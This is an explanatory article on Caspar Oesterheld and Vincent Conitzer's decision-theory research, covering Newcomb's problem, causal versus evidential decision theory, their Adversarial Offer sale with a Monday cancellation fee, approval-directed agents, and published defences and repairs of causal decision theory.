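# Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's joint work on decision theory for artificial agents

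## The problem of choosing when others can predict you

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Most decision theorists accept this but disagree about which probabilities to use, and the disagreement starts to matter when somebody has predicted the agent's choice before the agent makes it.

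Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, two computer scientists who began publishing together in 2020, have written a series of papers on choices of this kind. Much of this work builds on a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

Oesterheld and Conitzer give the usual version in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A being offers an agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. The being has already predicted the choice and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B. Its predictions are very accurate, and the agent knows all of this.

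According to causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Let q be the probability, before deciding, that the million is in box B. The agent's choice can't change what is in the boxes, so q is the same for both acts. Taking box B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second figure is higher whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

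Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. The choice counts as evidence about the prediction, even though it has no effect on it. Suppose the being is right 90% of the time, whichever way the agent goes:

- Box B alone: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

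An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the being's accuracy is above 50.05%.

EDT ranks an act a by E[U | a], the conditional expectation of utility U given a. One common version of CDT ranks it by E[U | do(a)]. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means, roughly, that the act is set from outside the situation, so that it is not evidence about anything that came before it. The two formulas probably rank the same act highest in most decisions in life. They can rank different acts highest in a Newcomb-like problem, where the agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause, such as an earlier prediction of that choice.

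A causal decision theorist who has just asked for both boxes agrees with one-boxers that she will probably find about $1,000, but she denies that this forecast should have guided her choice. One-boxers reply that they tend to end up richer. That argument has not settled the matter, partly because the philosopher James Joyce answers that the causal decision theorist gets as much as she can in the situation she is in, while the evidential decision theorist gives up $1,000.

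Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that winnings alone are a poor test of a decision theory, since for any theory someone could invent a problem that pays agents simply for using a different one. They look instead for cases where an agent gives up money it could have kept. Such cases also matter more in practice, because if followers of a theory will hand over money when offered the right deal, other people have a reason to offer it. A mistaken view about Nozick's boxes does no harm if nobody ever meets his being. The pair's best-known example, a sale they named the Adversarial Offer, is designed to make followers of CDT lose money in this way.

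### Guaranteed losses

The clearest kind of voluntary loss is a Dutch book, a set of deals that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow, and $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. She buys both for $120 and collects $100, so she loses $20 whatever the weather. Either purchase might look sensible alone, but something must be wrong with the beliefs or the rule of choice that led her to make both.

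A Dutch book is diachronic when its deals are offered at different times, and it is easy to construct an unfair one. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, reviews the main safeguard, which is that the bookie must not exploit information the agent lacks. A bookie who already knows how every bet will turn out can take money from anybody, so losing to such a bookie is no sign of irrationality. The safeguard also covers the timing of the offers. If a bet is offered only on Mondays, an agent who sees it can infer that it is Monday and should reconsider the price. A Dutch book is most troubling when the agent knows the bookie's entire plan from the outset and still accepts each deal.

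People disagree about how much a Dutch book proves, especially when the deals are spread over time. But some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept those arguments and then disregard Dutch books on other questions.

### Judging from before and from inside

A causal decision theorist can judge the same choice differently at different times. Suppose the being in Newcomb's problem predicts her choice from a brain scan at noon. At eleven o'clock she would pay to bind herself to taking only box B, because doing so would cause the being to fill it. At one o'clock, if she is not bound, she takes both boxes. Her values and decision theory are the same at both times, but by one o'clock she can no longer affect what is in the box.

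An evidential decision theorist has the same trouble in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Before looking, she would pay to commit to taking only one box. Once she sees the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she takes both.

Judging a choice ex ante means comparing policies before the situation begins. A policy specifies how the agent would choose in every case it might face, and the ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility at that point. Judging a choice from inside the situation means comparing single acts using what the agent believes at that moment. The choice is de se when those beliefs include beliefs about who, where or when the agent is.

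Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, has an example that pulls the two views apart with no predictor and no element of chance. A volunteer will wake exactly three times, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and each time she will press Left or Right. Afterwards she forgets the awakening, and nothing tells her which day it is. Her pay depends only on the total number of times she presses Right:

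| Times she presses Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Judged in advance, always pressing Left ($200) is better than always pressing Right ($100). But suppose that during one awakening, she is sure she does the same thing on both other days. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right today raises her pay from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on those days, pressing Right today raises it from $0 to $100. Pressing Right gains her $100 in either case, so as a causal decision theorist she presses it. Because every awakening is alike, she reasons this way all three times and receives only $100.

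Her difficulty is that she has to coordinate with selves she cannot remember or contact. Her beliefs are not the cause, since nobody would dispute giving each day a probability of one third. An evidential decision theorist would press Left, because she would treat her own press as evidence that she also presses Left on the other two days.

Conitzer leaves open whether the ex ante view is right, despite its appeal. He notes that one could instead hold that a person who has woken up should no longer care what looked best beforehand and should do as well as she can by her present beliefs. The question of whether a good theory must make the two views agree comes up again whenever the agent forgets, or whenever someone else has predicted its choice.

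### Why programs meet such problems

No human has met Nozick's predictor, but such a predictor is easy to build when the agent is software. If the agent is a deterministic program, anyone who has its source code can run it on the same input and learn its choice in advance with perfect accuracy, no matter how the program reasons.

Copying creates the same kind of problem without any predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players are copies of the same program, each one's choice is very strong evidence of the other's. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that successful software normally exists in many copies. Present-day copies may interact only in ways their programmers set in advance,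 but he expects later systems to choose more freely.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Oesterheld said that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for people, because an AI system's makers can give it any goals and alter its source code. He noted that human organisations are partly transparent too, since anyone can ask members of the US Congress how they feel about an issue and predict something of what Congress will do. He also expected real dealings between AI systems to be fuzzier than the limiting case of programs that can read each other completely.

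### Which theory does a trained agent follow?

If artificial agents will face Newcomb-like problems, their designers might want to choose which decision theory the agents use. Oesterheld showed that this is not as simple as writing CDT or EDT into the program. He studied approval-directed agents, which choose the act they expect an overseer to score highest, rather than aiming directly at results in the world. The overseer scores each act after the agent takes it. He meant this to model reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in whatever way gets it the most reward.

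If the score R estimates how much utility U the designers gained, the problem involves two expectations, one nested in the other. The overseer estimates utility from the act a and its own observations o, using either E[U | a, o] or E[U | do(a), o]. The agent estimates its score using either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)]. The agent and the overseer may follow different decision theories, and which one prevails depends on what the overseer sees.

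In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate being, if the overseer sees how much money the agent receives, the score is that payoff under either of the overseer's formulas. The agent's own decision theory therefore determines its choice, with a CDT agent taking both boxes and an EDT agent taking one.

Now suppose the overseer can't see the payout and must score the agent on its choice alone. The overseer's decision theory then determines what the agent does. An overseer using EDT scores one box at 900,000 and two boxes at 101,000, so even a CDT agent will take one box, because its choice causes its score. An overseer using CDT scores two boxes 1,000 higher than one, so even an EDT agent will take both.

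The general proof uses the law of total expectation: the average of the estimates one might hold after seeing more evidence equals one's current estimate. Applying this law reduces the nested expectations to a single one, and the algebra then shows whose formula remains.

The result creates a dilemma for an overseer who believes in CDT. Once the agent has acted, she agrees that the ordinary conditional expectation is the most accurate estimate of the utility gained. But if she sees only the choice and rewards the agent according to that estimate, she gets an agent that takes one box, which she considers a mistake. To avoid this, she has to misstate the value of what the agent did.

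If designers want the overseer's judgement to govern the agent's choices, the overseer must score each act before learning its outcome. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning.

The model covers only single decisions by an agent that already has a picture of the world, and it does not establish which theory, if any, real reinforcement learning algorithms follow. It also leaves out the link between an agent's choice and its copy's, because standard causal graphs cannot represent it. This omission is more awkward, since the work is partly motivated by the fact that code can be copied. Oesterheld expects the result to hold with the link included, though his proofs do not directly apply to every way of adding it.

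### The two authors

Conitzer received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2006 and then spent more than fifteen years at Duke University, where he became a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy. In 2015 he published two papers in *Synthese* on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what to believe on waking with no memory of earlier awakenings. In one he built a Dutch book against EDT, which he judged a serious blow to the theory. In the other he wrote that he was not willing to dismiss CDT. In 2021 he and Oesterheld called the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, so their joint work is not a defense of either theory.

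Oesterheld came to Duke from the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, and Conitzer's CV lists him as a doctoral student from 2018. In September of that year, a National Science Foundation grant began funding work on designing the preferences, beliefs and identities of artificial agents. The grant later supported the paper on extracting money. Besides the work on approval, Oesterheld wrote *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), which studies games whose players submit programs that can read one another's code. DBLP's bibliography page, *Caspar Oesterheld*, dates the first joint papers to 2020.

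In 2022 the collaboration moved to Carnegie Mellon, where Conitzer came to lead the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab and Oesterheld became its assistant director. The lab started with gifts of $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. Oesterheld has since finished his doctorate and, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, works at Redwood Research on how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.

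The papers address what makes a choice good for an agent that others can predict. One answer is the act that does best given what the others have already done. Another is the act that belongs to the best policy, taking into account what others will do because they foresee it. The two rarely conflict for an agent that nobody can predict, and human intuitions about rational choice developed in roughly that condition. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer writes that AI agents can be made fundamentally unlike human ones, and that many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even belief begin to fail as a result.

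## A sale in which a causal decision theorist expects to lose money

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and usually goes home with $1,000, so she does not lose money. Charging her admission would not change this, because she expects box B to be empty and will not pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer needed a problem in which she would knowingly enter a losing deal, so they built one around a seller and two closed boxes.

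In the Adversarial Offer, the boxes B1 and B2 cost $1 each, and the buyer may purchase at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both boxes therefore contain $3 if she predicted that he would buy neither, and otherwise only one does. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both she and the buyer know this. The buyer is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about how much money he can expect on average, and he has no coin or other random device whose result she cannot foresee.

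### Two values for the same box

Suppose the buyer takes B1. It contains money only if the seller failed to predict this, which has a probability of 0.25. Her expected profit is therefore

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

The calculation is the same for B2. The buyer expects to lose 25 cents on either box and loses nothing if he declines. An evidential decision theorist values each box conditional on buying it, so he declines.

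A causal decision theorist cannot change yesterday's prediction, so he uses the probabilities he held before taking his own choice into account. Let p1 be his probability that the seller predicted B1, p2 his probability that she predicted B2, and p0 his probability that she predicted no purchase. These add up to 1. B1 contains money if she predicted B2 or no purchase, which has probability p0 + p2. For B2 the probability is p0 + p1. Adding the two gives

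2p0 + p1 + p2 = 1 + p0,

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below one half, so at least one box seems to him to have a 50% chance or better of containing $3. That box looks worth at least $1.50. After paying the dollar he expects to gain at least 50 cents, so he buys.

He cannot avoid this result by holding different beliefs about the seller:

| Probability that she predicted B1 / B2 / no purchase | B1 looks worth | B2 looks worth | He buys |
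|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% / 0% | $1.50 | $1.50 | Either |
| 80% / 20% / 0% | $0.60 | $2.40 | B2 |
| 30% / 20% / 50% | $2.10 | $2.40 | B2 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | $3.00 | $3.00 | Either |

A buyer who is sure that the seller expects him to walk away will still buy a box, because he believes that both boxes contain money.

The buyer can consistently think that the seller is right 75% of the time and that a box has an even chance of containing money. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to take either box. Then B1 is empty half of the time overall, but three quarters of the time when he buys it. A causal decision theorist uses the overall figure, reasoning that buying B1 does not remove any money from it.

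Once he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller. He now knows which box he took, so he thinks it is probably empty and worth only 75 cents. He could have predicted this change of mind. If he becomes sure that he will take B1, then B2 looks worth at least $2.25, so he prefers B2. If he becomes sure that he will take B2, he prefers B1 for the same reason. Some causal decision theorists respond to this instability by changing the theory. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a form of CDT on which an option must still look best when the agent chooses it, and he sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. The derivation above applies to orthodox CDT, in which the agent evaluates his options by the beliefs he had before deliberating.

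### How accurate the seller has to be

A seller who is right 75% of the time has accuracy to spare. Suppose instead that she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε can be any positive amount up to one half. She knows that a CDT buyer always takes one of the boxes, so she puts a prize of x dollars in the one she predicts he will leave. Her scheme works if it meets two conditions:

- The buyer must want a box. At least one box seems to him to have an even chance or better of containing the prize, so x/2 must be more than $1. This means that x must be more than $2.
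- The seller must make a profit. The box he buys contains the prize only when she is wrong, which has probability 1/2 − ε, so (1/2 − ε)x must be less than $1. This means that x must be less than $2/(1 − 2ε).

The upper limit is above $2 whenever ε is above zero, so there is always a prize that satisfies both conditions.

| Seller's accuracy | Prize must lie between | Example prize | One box looks worth at least | Seller's expected profit |
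|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 and $2.04 | $2.02 | $1.01 | $0.01 |
| 60% | $2.00 and $2.50 | $2.20 | $1.10 | $0.12 |
| 75% | $2.00 and $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $0.25 |
| 90% | $2.00 and $10.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $0.70 |

To maximize profit, the seller would lower the prize from the original story's $3 to barely more than $2. The seller would then earn nearly 2ε dollars per sale on average, or almost 50 cents at 75% accuracy.

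A seller who guesses at random is right half of the time, so she needs only a slight advantage over guessing. People are probably predictable enough to give her one. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the sale to rock-paper-scissors, in which most players follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. They mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that were not ties. A buyer who chose with a truly unpredictable coin might avoid being exploited in the original sale, but Oesterheld and Conitzer also devised versions that work against buyers who randomise.

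### Paying to avoid the sale

The buyer loses money only on average, since one time in four he gets $3 for his dollar. A defender of CDT can also object that the loss is an expected loss, and the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. A guaranteed loss would avoid both objections. If the seller predicted perfectly, the Adversarial Offer would already be a Dutch book, since the box the buyer chose would always be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a guaranteed loss that did not require perfect predictions.

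The seller could let the buyer return the box for a small fee. He regrets his purchase as soon as he makes it, so he would accept. But he knows all the rules in advance, and if he foresees that he will return the box, he may not buy it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will pay this fee, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. He could decline both the cancellation and the boxes and lose nothing.

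A causal decision theorist pays 20 cents on Monday to cancel the sale. He knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, although he may not know which one, and he believes that whichever box he buys will have only a 25% chance of containing $3. He therefore expects to lose 25 cents if the sale goes ahead (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), which is more than the 20 cents he pays to cancel it. He loses those 20 cents whatever is in the boxes.

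His view of the boxes changes between the two days even though he learns nothing new about them. On Monday, he forecasts Tuesday's purchase as he would forecast the weather, so his estimate matches an outside observer's. On Tuesday, the purchase is the act he is evaluating, so he treats the contents of each box as independent of what he does, and one box looks like a bargain.

The problem is that he uses CDT on Tuesday. Paying the fee on Monday is a sensible precaution if he expects to choose badly the next day. If he follows EDT on Monday but knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday, he still pays, because he expects to lose 25 cents otherwise. If he follows CDT on Monday but knows he will follow EDT on Tuesday, he has no reason to pay, because he expects not to buy a box. The seller's preferences also fit this explanation. If she thinks he will buy a box, she hopes he refuses the Monday offer,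 because she expects to gain 25 cents from the sale and only 20 from the fee.

The seller knows what she predicted, which may seem to give her an unfair advantage over the buyer. To avoid this, a third party can make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over closed. If the seller never looks inside, she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, and he still pays the 20 cents.

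### Why losing money is worse than missing a million

Causal decision theorists have a good explanation for why they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells, who think taking both boxes is right, call it unequal environmental fortune. People who take one box almost always choose in a room that contains more than $1,000,000, while people who take both almost always choose in a room that contains $1,000.

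The buyer in the Adversarial Offer has no such excuse, because he could have kept his dollar whatever the seller had predicted. A buyer who predictably declines does tend to face fuller boxes, since the seller fills both when he expects the buyer to decline. But that buyer takes nothing from either box, so the extra money does not explain why he does better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think the sale is a stronger objection to CDT than Newcomb's problem is, because the buyer could have avoided the loss and the seller has a motive to inflict it. A defender can still insist that the purchase looked profitable given the buyer's beliefs at the time. This defense is harder to make for the Monday fee, because on Monday the buyer already expects to lose money on Tuesday.

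### Earlier and parallel cases

*Death in Damascus*, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, is an older problem with a structure similar to that of the two boxes. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book correctly states where he will be. Whichever city he chooses, his decision is strong evidence that his appointment is there. As with the boxes, each option looks worse once he expects to choose it. But the man has no safe third option, and an evidential decision theorist would fare just as badly, so the story gives little reason to prefer one theory to the other.

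The closest published precedent is Spencer and Wells's Frustrater case, which adds the safe option. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes together contain $100. If a reliable predictor predicted that she would take one box, the whole $100 is in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, each box contains $50. Whatever she believes, the causal expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is $50 or more. CDT therefore never favours the envelope, even though an agent who takes a box will probably find it empty.

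That proof is nearly the same as the one for the Adversarial Offer, and the cases are similar too. Subtracting $40 from every payoff in the Frustrater turns the envelope into a refusal to buy and each box into a $40 purchase that may return $100. Shifting every payoff equally doesn't change what either theory recommends. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge the resemblance and point out that the earlier case does not produce an expected financial loss. Their case adds a seller who profits from the agent's mistake. This matters for their practical argument, but someone unpersuaded by the Frustrater could reasonably be unpersuaded by the sale too. Both cases also depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, shows that a causal decision theorist who dislikes risk enough can take the envelope.

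Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, independently devised an almost identical problem as a repeated game. A player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If a predictor has guessed the player's word, the player loses 1 unit and the game repeats. If the guess was wrong, the player gains 3 units and the game ends. A causal decision theorist always thinks one of the two words has at least an even chance of beating the predictor, so he expects playing to gain him at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. Against a very good predictor, he keeps playing and keeps losing. Armstrong's version shows that past losses do not help him, because he applies the same reasoning in every round. It does not include a way to guarantee a loss when the predictor is imperfect.

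The AI safety researcher Abram Demski did find a guaranteed loss. In Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a causal decision theorist facing Death in Damascus gives himself a 50% chance of survival. As he chooses a city, a bookie offers him a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if he lives. He expects to gain half a unit, so he accepts. Right after choosing, he expects to die, so he also accepts when the bookie offers him half a unit now in return for 3 if he survives. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies.

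Demski's bookie reverses the first deal after the agent has chosen. In the Adversarial Offer, this kind of design fails if the buyer foresees the reversal. Demski avoids the problem by having the bookie make the second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first. Refusing the first bet then wouldn't stop the agent from taking the second, so the first still looks worth having. Demski drew a broader conclusion than Oesterheld and Conitzer did. He concluded that an agent's causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act it has some chance of taking. He had corresponded with Oesterheld, who was already working on similar ideas.

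The nearest parallel to the Monday fee is Two Rooms, a case from Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*. An agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater, where she could take an envelope containing $40. If she follows CDT, she knows that she would take a box there instead and probably find it empty, so she settles for $35. Spencer locates the fault where Oesterheld and Conitzer do. Avoiding the second room is reasonable given how she would choose there, and her mistake is being disposed to choose that way. The cases differ in that she only gives up an extra $5, while the buyer who pays on Monday ends up with less than he started with.

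Spencer credits Oesterheld and Conitzer as well as the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who had earlier argued that causal decision theorists can be exploited through sequences of choices. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed also describes a single choice in which CDT favours a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, a single choice guarantees a loss only if the seller is infallible.

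Spencer adapts one of Ahmed's sequences. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and a $50 debt if it foresaw that she would take both. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, she must either bet $75 to win $25 that the prediction was right, or bet $25 to win $75 that it was wrong.

| Her two choices | Opaque box contains $50 | Opaque box contains a $50 debt |
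|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet on "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, then bet on "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet on "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, then bet on "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

If the predictor is right much more than 75% of the time, she will bet on "right" at the second stage, and she knows this from the start. Suppose she thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely. Taking one box then has a causal expected value of 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25, and taking both boxes is worth −$15, so she takes both. She is certain to lose $15, although another pair of choices would have guaranteed her $25.

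Despite this, Spencer thinks that both of her choices may be rational, and he denies that exploitability alone refutes CDT. Her earlier and later selves value the four outcomes differently, so they can face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. He does not excuse the choices in Two Rooms this way. If the agent thinks that A and B are equally likely to contain the $100, each box looks worth $50 at both stages, and the envelope is worth $40. Both selves therefore rank everything in the second room above the $35 she settles for. The same seems to be true of the Monday fee. With even odds on the boxes, she expects to gain 50 cents by buying either and loses nothing by declining, so both selves rank every choice available on Tuesday above losing 20 cents.

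## Can causal decision theory be defended or repaired?

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer five possible defences of causal decision theory (CDT) in their paper. A defender could say that nobody can set up the sale, that the sale has no bearing on CDT, that the loss is acceptable, or that a modified CDT avoids the loss. The fifth option is to give up taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have since published versions of most of these defences, often in reply to Spencer and Wells's Frustrater case, which rests on nearly the same proof.

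### Could the buyer be unpredictable?

Any accuracy above one half is enough for the seller to profit, so the buyer is safe only if he is completely unpredictable. A defender could make this part of the theory, so that nobody truly follows CDT unless he can out-think the seller or act randomly enough to confuse her. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, so no such program could count as following CDT, however it reasoned.

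Neal (2026) defends CDT but grants, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, that a predictor using present-day methods could exploit statistical patterns to predict people's choices modestly well, and that this would be enough to create a real Newcomb problem. He thinks taking both boxes is right in such cases. He denies that anyone could realistically set up Ahmed's sequence, in which the agent faces Newcomb's problem and then bets on the prediction. Someone might try to extend that argument to the Monday fee, which also involves two choices, but the basic sale involves only one.

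The buyer has a better defence if he can toss a coin whose result the seller can't foresee and let it pick the box. He then has at least an even chance of finding $3, so he gains at least 50 cents on average.

But orthodox CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the coin. By his estimate, tossing is worth the average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the value of the better box. He is willing to toss only if the boxes look equally good, and even then he could break the tie alphabetically without violating CDT. The seller can also remove the tie by always adding a cent to B1.

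Ahmed makes a similar point with a version of Death in Damascus, which Solomon discusses. The man may toss a coin that Death cannot foresee, which gives him a 50% chance of survival. If he picks a city himself, he will almost certainly die. Orthodox CDT still recommends going to whichever city he thinks Death is less likely to visit. Solomon doubts that the coin is better, because it helps the man if Death is waiting in the city he would have picked and hurts him if Death is in the other one. This reply treats those two possibilities as equally likely even though the man's own pick is evidence about which one is true, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept CDT.

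Some followers of CDT might still toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider three ways for the seller to respond:

- **She punishes a toss she predicts.** She leaves both boxes empty if she expects the buyer to toss. She can't foresee how the coin will land, but she can predict whether he will reach for it. This doesn't reliably make money, because a buyer who thinks she expects a toss will believe that both boxes are empty and keep his dollar.
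- **She punishes a toss she sees.** She watches the buyer and empties both boxes if he tosses. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so he expects to lose about $1 by buying at random. He never tosses, and the sale works as before.
- **She raises the prize.** She punishes predicted tosses but offers more money when the buyer is more confident that both boxes are empty. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of this, at least one box still seems to have a 25% chance of containing the prize, and a prize of just over $4 will tempt him.

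If the seller raises the prize above $4, she must predict more accurately, because she profits only if the box the buyer chooses is empty more than 75% of the time. She also has to know what he believes. Watching him is simpler, and Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think it less realistic than predicting him. The coin therefore protects the buyer only if the seller lets him use it freely.

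Someone could accept all this and reply that CDT was never meant for such sales, so its performance in them is irrelevant. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they can say little against this defense, but they expect few decision theorists to like it. The sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, where CDT is supposed to show its advantage over EDT. Anyone designing a predictable agent would also need a theory that covers such sales.

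### Accepting the loss

Another defence accepts that the buyer loses money but denies that this makes him irrational. This defence is most promising against the Monday fee, because choices made at different times often conflict. Followers of CDT and of EDT would each, in some version of Newcomb's problem, pay in advance to commit to taking one box, but would later take both if they had not committed. Neither side usually treats this as a refutation.

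Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in those versions something happens between the two choices. After the predictor scans her brain, the causal decision theorist can no longer affect what is in the box. Similarly, the evidential decision theorist's choice is no longer evidence about what the transparent boxes hold once she has looked into them. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer cannot affect it on either day. His valuation changes only because he is now making the purchase that he was forecasting on Monday.

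This argument holds whatever one thinks of Dutch books, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's other argument depends on them. Philosophers who defend an inconsistency over time often do so by showing that nobody can use it to impose a guaranteed loss, and in this case somebody can. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that more research is needed on what sequences of choices can prove about a decision theory. Even if defenders of causal decision theory dismiss every argument based on such sequences, they still have to explain the single sale.

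Spencer offers a way to criticise the fee without assuming that exploitable agents are irrational. In his terms, a decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows that some option in it would yield that amount, and it forces an amount if she knows that every option would. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees an amount to one that forces a smaller amount. His reason is that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options.

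The buyer can guarantee $0 in Tuesday's sale by refusing both boxes, while paying the fee to avoid the sale means losing 20 cents. By Spencer's principle, a rational buyer would therefore let the sale go ahead. The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly, since they may sensibly pay to protect themselves. But a defender of CDT can't appeal to this exception, because she holds that the buyer's choice on Tuesday will be rational.

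A harder case for both sides comes from Gallow, in *Escaping the cycle*. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has taken A:

| | Predictor expected the agent to keep A | Predictor expected a swap for B |
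|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | −$100 |
| Pay $60 and take B | $40 | −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in either column, so a causal decision theorist swaps and usually ends up $60 poorer. An evidential decision theorist keeps her box and usually breaks even. Gallow grants that such results look damning, but he argues that CDT seems inconsistent here only because people misunderstand when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

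According to Schwarz, Gallow also compares the agent's earlier and later selves to separate people who ruin a shared resource although each acts reasonably. Schwarz thinks the comparison fails because both selves care only about the same final sum, and people who cared only about the group's total would not ruin the resource. He thinks the case resembles Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gives worse boxes to people who will swap. An agent who swaps was holding a $100 debt, while one who keeps her box has at worst an empty one.

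Schwarz's explanation can't justify paying the 20-cent fee on Monday. The agent in Gallow's case is better off for having paid the $60, given what is already in the boxes. But the buyer who pays the 20 cents is worse off than if he had refused both offers, whatever the boxes contain.

### Choices that survive being chosen

Many attempts to repair CDT require an option to be ratifiable. An option is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it highest after the agent learns that she will take it and updates her beliefs about the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who knows she will take one box expects it to contain the million, but she would still prefer to have the extra $1,000 as well.

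In the sale, none of the three options passes. If the seller is right 75% of the time whatever the buyer does, the profits look like this:

| What he knows he will do | Expected profit from it | What looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | B2, by at least $1.50 |
| Buy B2 | −$0.25 | B1, by at least $1.50 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | Either box, by at least $1.25 |

If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, letting it choose between the boxes is ratifiable, and he makes money. This fails if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. A buyer who knows he will toss the coin then expects empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar, so again no option is ratifiable. A defender of causal decision theory could insist that the buyer must be able to hide even whether he is randomising, but Oesterheld and Conitzer think this amounts to declaring Newcomb-like problems impossible.

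Solomon favours an approach, developed by Joyce among others, on which an agent keeps deliberating until her beliefs stop changing. She calculates what each option is worth, becomes more confident that she will take the best one, revises her beliefs about the prediction and repeats the process. In the sale, the buyer ends up thinking he is equally likely to buy either box. Each box then looks worth $1.50, and he no longer wavers but still buys. Solomon finds the same with the Frustrater, where the agent's confidence that she will take the safe envelope falls to zero.

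Under Schwarz's version of CDT, the buyer should not choose any of the three options, because none would look best once he had chosen it. He should remain undecided, and something other than a rational choice will settle what he does. If the seller can't predict what that will be, the buyer makes a profit on average. He then does better than a follower of EDT and has no reason to pay on Monday.

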